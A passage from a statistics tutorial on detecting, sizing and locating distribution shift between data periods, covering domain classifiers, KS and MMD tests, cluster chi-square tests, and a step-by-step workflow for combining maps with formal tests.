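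The halves contain fewer items than the full periods, and small samples look more scattered, so the analyst should use the same number of items for the real picture. The analyst also needs more than one split. With 19 control pictures and one real one in random order, a colleague who hasn't seen the data has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one by luck, so a correct pick is significant at the 5% level.

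Comparing random halves of the data shows sampling variation but not the ordinary change from one period to the next. Comparing two earlier periods shows how much the data usually change. If papers from 2018 and 2019 differ as much as papers from 2019 and 2020, the change from 2019 to 2020 is real but not unusual.

### When a significant result does not matter

With enough data, a test detects differences too small to matter. Suppose one coordinate rises by 0.006 standard deviations and each period has a million items. The rise is more than four standard errors, so the p-value is tiny, but the best guess of an item's period from that coordinate is right only 50.1% of the time. Roca and colleagues warn that with very many cells their test can detect real but unimportant differences between similar mice. They recommend reporting the KS gap to show how large a difference is, and comparing it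 with the gap between samples known to differ.

Rabanser and colleagues found an unexpected but harmless shift between MNIST's original training and test images. The images the domain classifier assigned most confidently were often sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. Comparing the two sets of sixes directly gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. In another experiment, the earlier photographs showed objects from one side and the later ones from the other. The tests detected the change, but a classifier trained on the earlier photographs remained accurate.

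To judge harm without labelling all the later data, they suggest labelling only the items that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the later period and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. The method requires someone who can supply correct labels, and it may overstate the average harm because it measures accuracy on the most unusual items.

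Evidence on whether the size of a shift predicts harm is mixed. *TabMF* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between the distance between two datasets' representations and the loss of accuracy, but over only nine tasks. *The Geometric Canary* reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.92 for three measures on 15 language models, but the shift was artificial noise, which damages a model more as it grows. For detectors of machine-written text, *Detecting the Machine* (2026) finds correlations of only −0.37 and −0.32 for one common distance, neither significant. Distance seems to predict harm well when one kind of damage varies in strength, but poorly when the shifts differ in kind.

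Hinder and colleagues add that a steady error rate does not show that the distribution is stable, because a model's error depends on the kind of model as well as the data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) tests whether each feature's contribution to the model's predictions has changed, so changes in features the model ignores should have little effect on the result.

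### Finding what moved

Once a test finds a shift, the analyst has to locate it. The quickest way to start is to sort the held-out items by the domain classifier's predicted probability that they are "later". The most typical new items come first, and looking at twenty of them often shows what they have in common. Rabanser and colleagues found the tilted sixes this way.

When the coordinates are meaningful measurements, the corrected KS tests list the ones that moved, and a domain classifier trained without a suspect feature shows whether the shift survives its removal. Neither helps much with the 768 numbers of a text encoder. There it is better to look for groups of items. The analyst clusters the pooled data without using the dates and compares the number of items from each period in each group with the number expected if the mix were unchanged:

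X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

If group A falls from 700 items to 300 while group B rises from 300 to 700, all four expected counts are 500, and X² = 4 × 200²/500 = 320. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

A distribution can change because the proportions of its groups change or because the points within the groups change. Roca and colleagues distinguished these two causes by drawing lymph node cells at random so that each cell type was as common as in the spleen. The samples still differed, so the cells within the types differed too. The test also found a difference when they changed only the proportions of cell types in the spleen sample. For documents, one can match the mix of topics between the periods and test again in the same way.

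*Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) uses regression instead of fixed groups. For each point in the original space, a model estimates the probability that an item found there comes from the later period. If nothing has changed, the probability at every point equals the later period's share of all items. Regions where it is clearly above or below that share have gained or lost items relative to the rest. Colouring each dot on a joint map by this probability shows a quantity computed from the original data.

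Searching many regions will always turn up some that look unusual, so an analyst should look for suspicious regions in one half of the data, test them on the other half, and correct for the number of regions tested.

### Using a map and a test together

1. Choose the periods, the encoder and the test before looking at the data. Encode both periods with the same encoder, process them in the same way, and remove identifiers, dates and duplicates.
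2. Split each period at random into an exploration half and a confirmation half.
3. Draw a joint map of the exploration half, with PCA starting positions, the dots in random order and several perplexities. Draw the same map with shuffled colours, and a joint map of two random halves of the earlier period.
4. Write down each pattern that the controls lack as a claim about the original data, such as "the later period has a larger share of papers whose nearest neighbours are about vaccines".
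5. On the confirmation half, run a domain classifier, and MMD or energy distance with label shuffling, for the overall question. Then test each claim separately in the original representations and correct for the number of claims.
6. Compare the size of the difference with the difference between two earlier periods. If a model depends on the data, label some later items and measure its accuracy.

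If the overall tests find a shift that the map does not show, the result of the tests stands.

The published account should give the number of items in each period, the encoder and its version, the kind of map, its settings and how many maps the analyst tried. For each test it should give the representation, the number of shuffles, the p-value and a measure of effect size such as the AUC, along with the same measure for the two earlier periods. It should also list the patterns that failed the test, since readers need to know how many were tested to judge one that passed.
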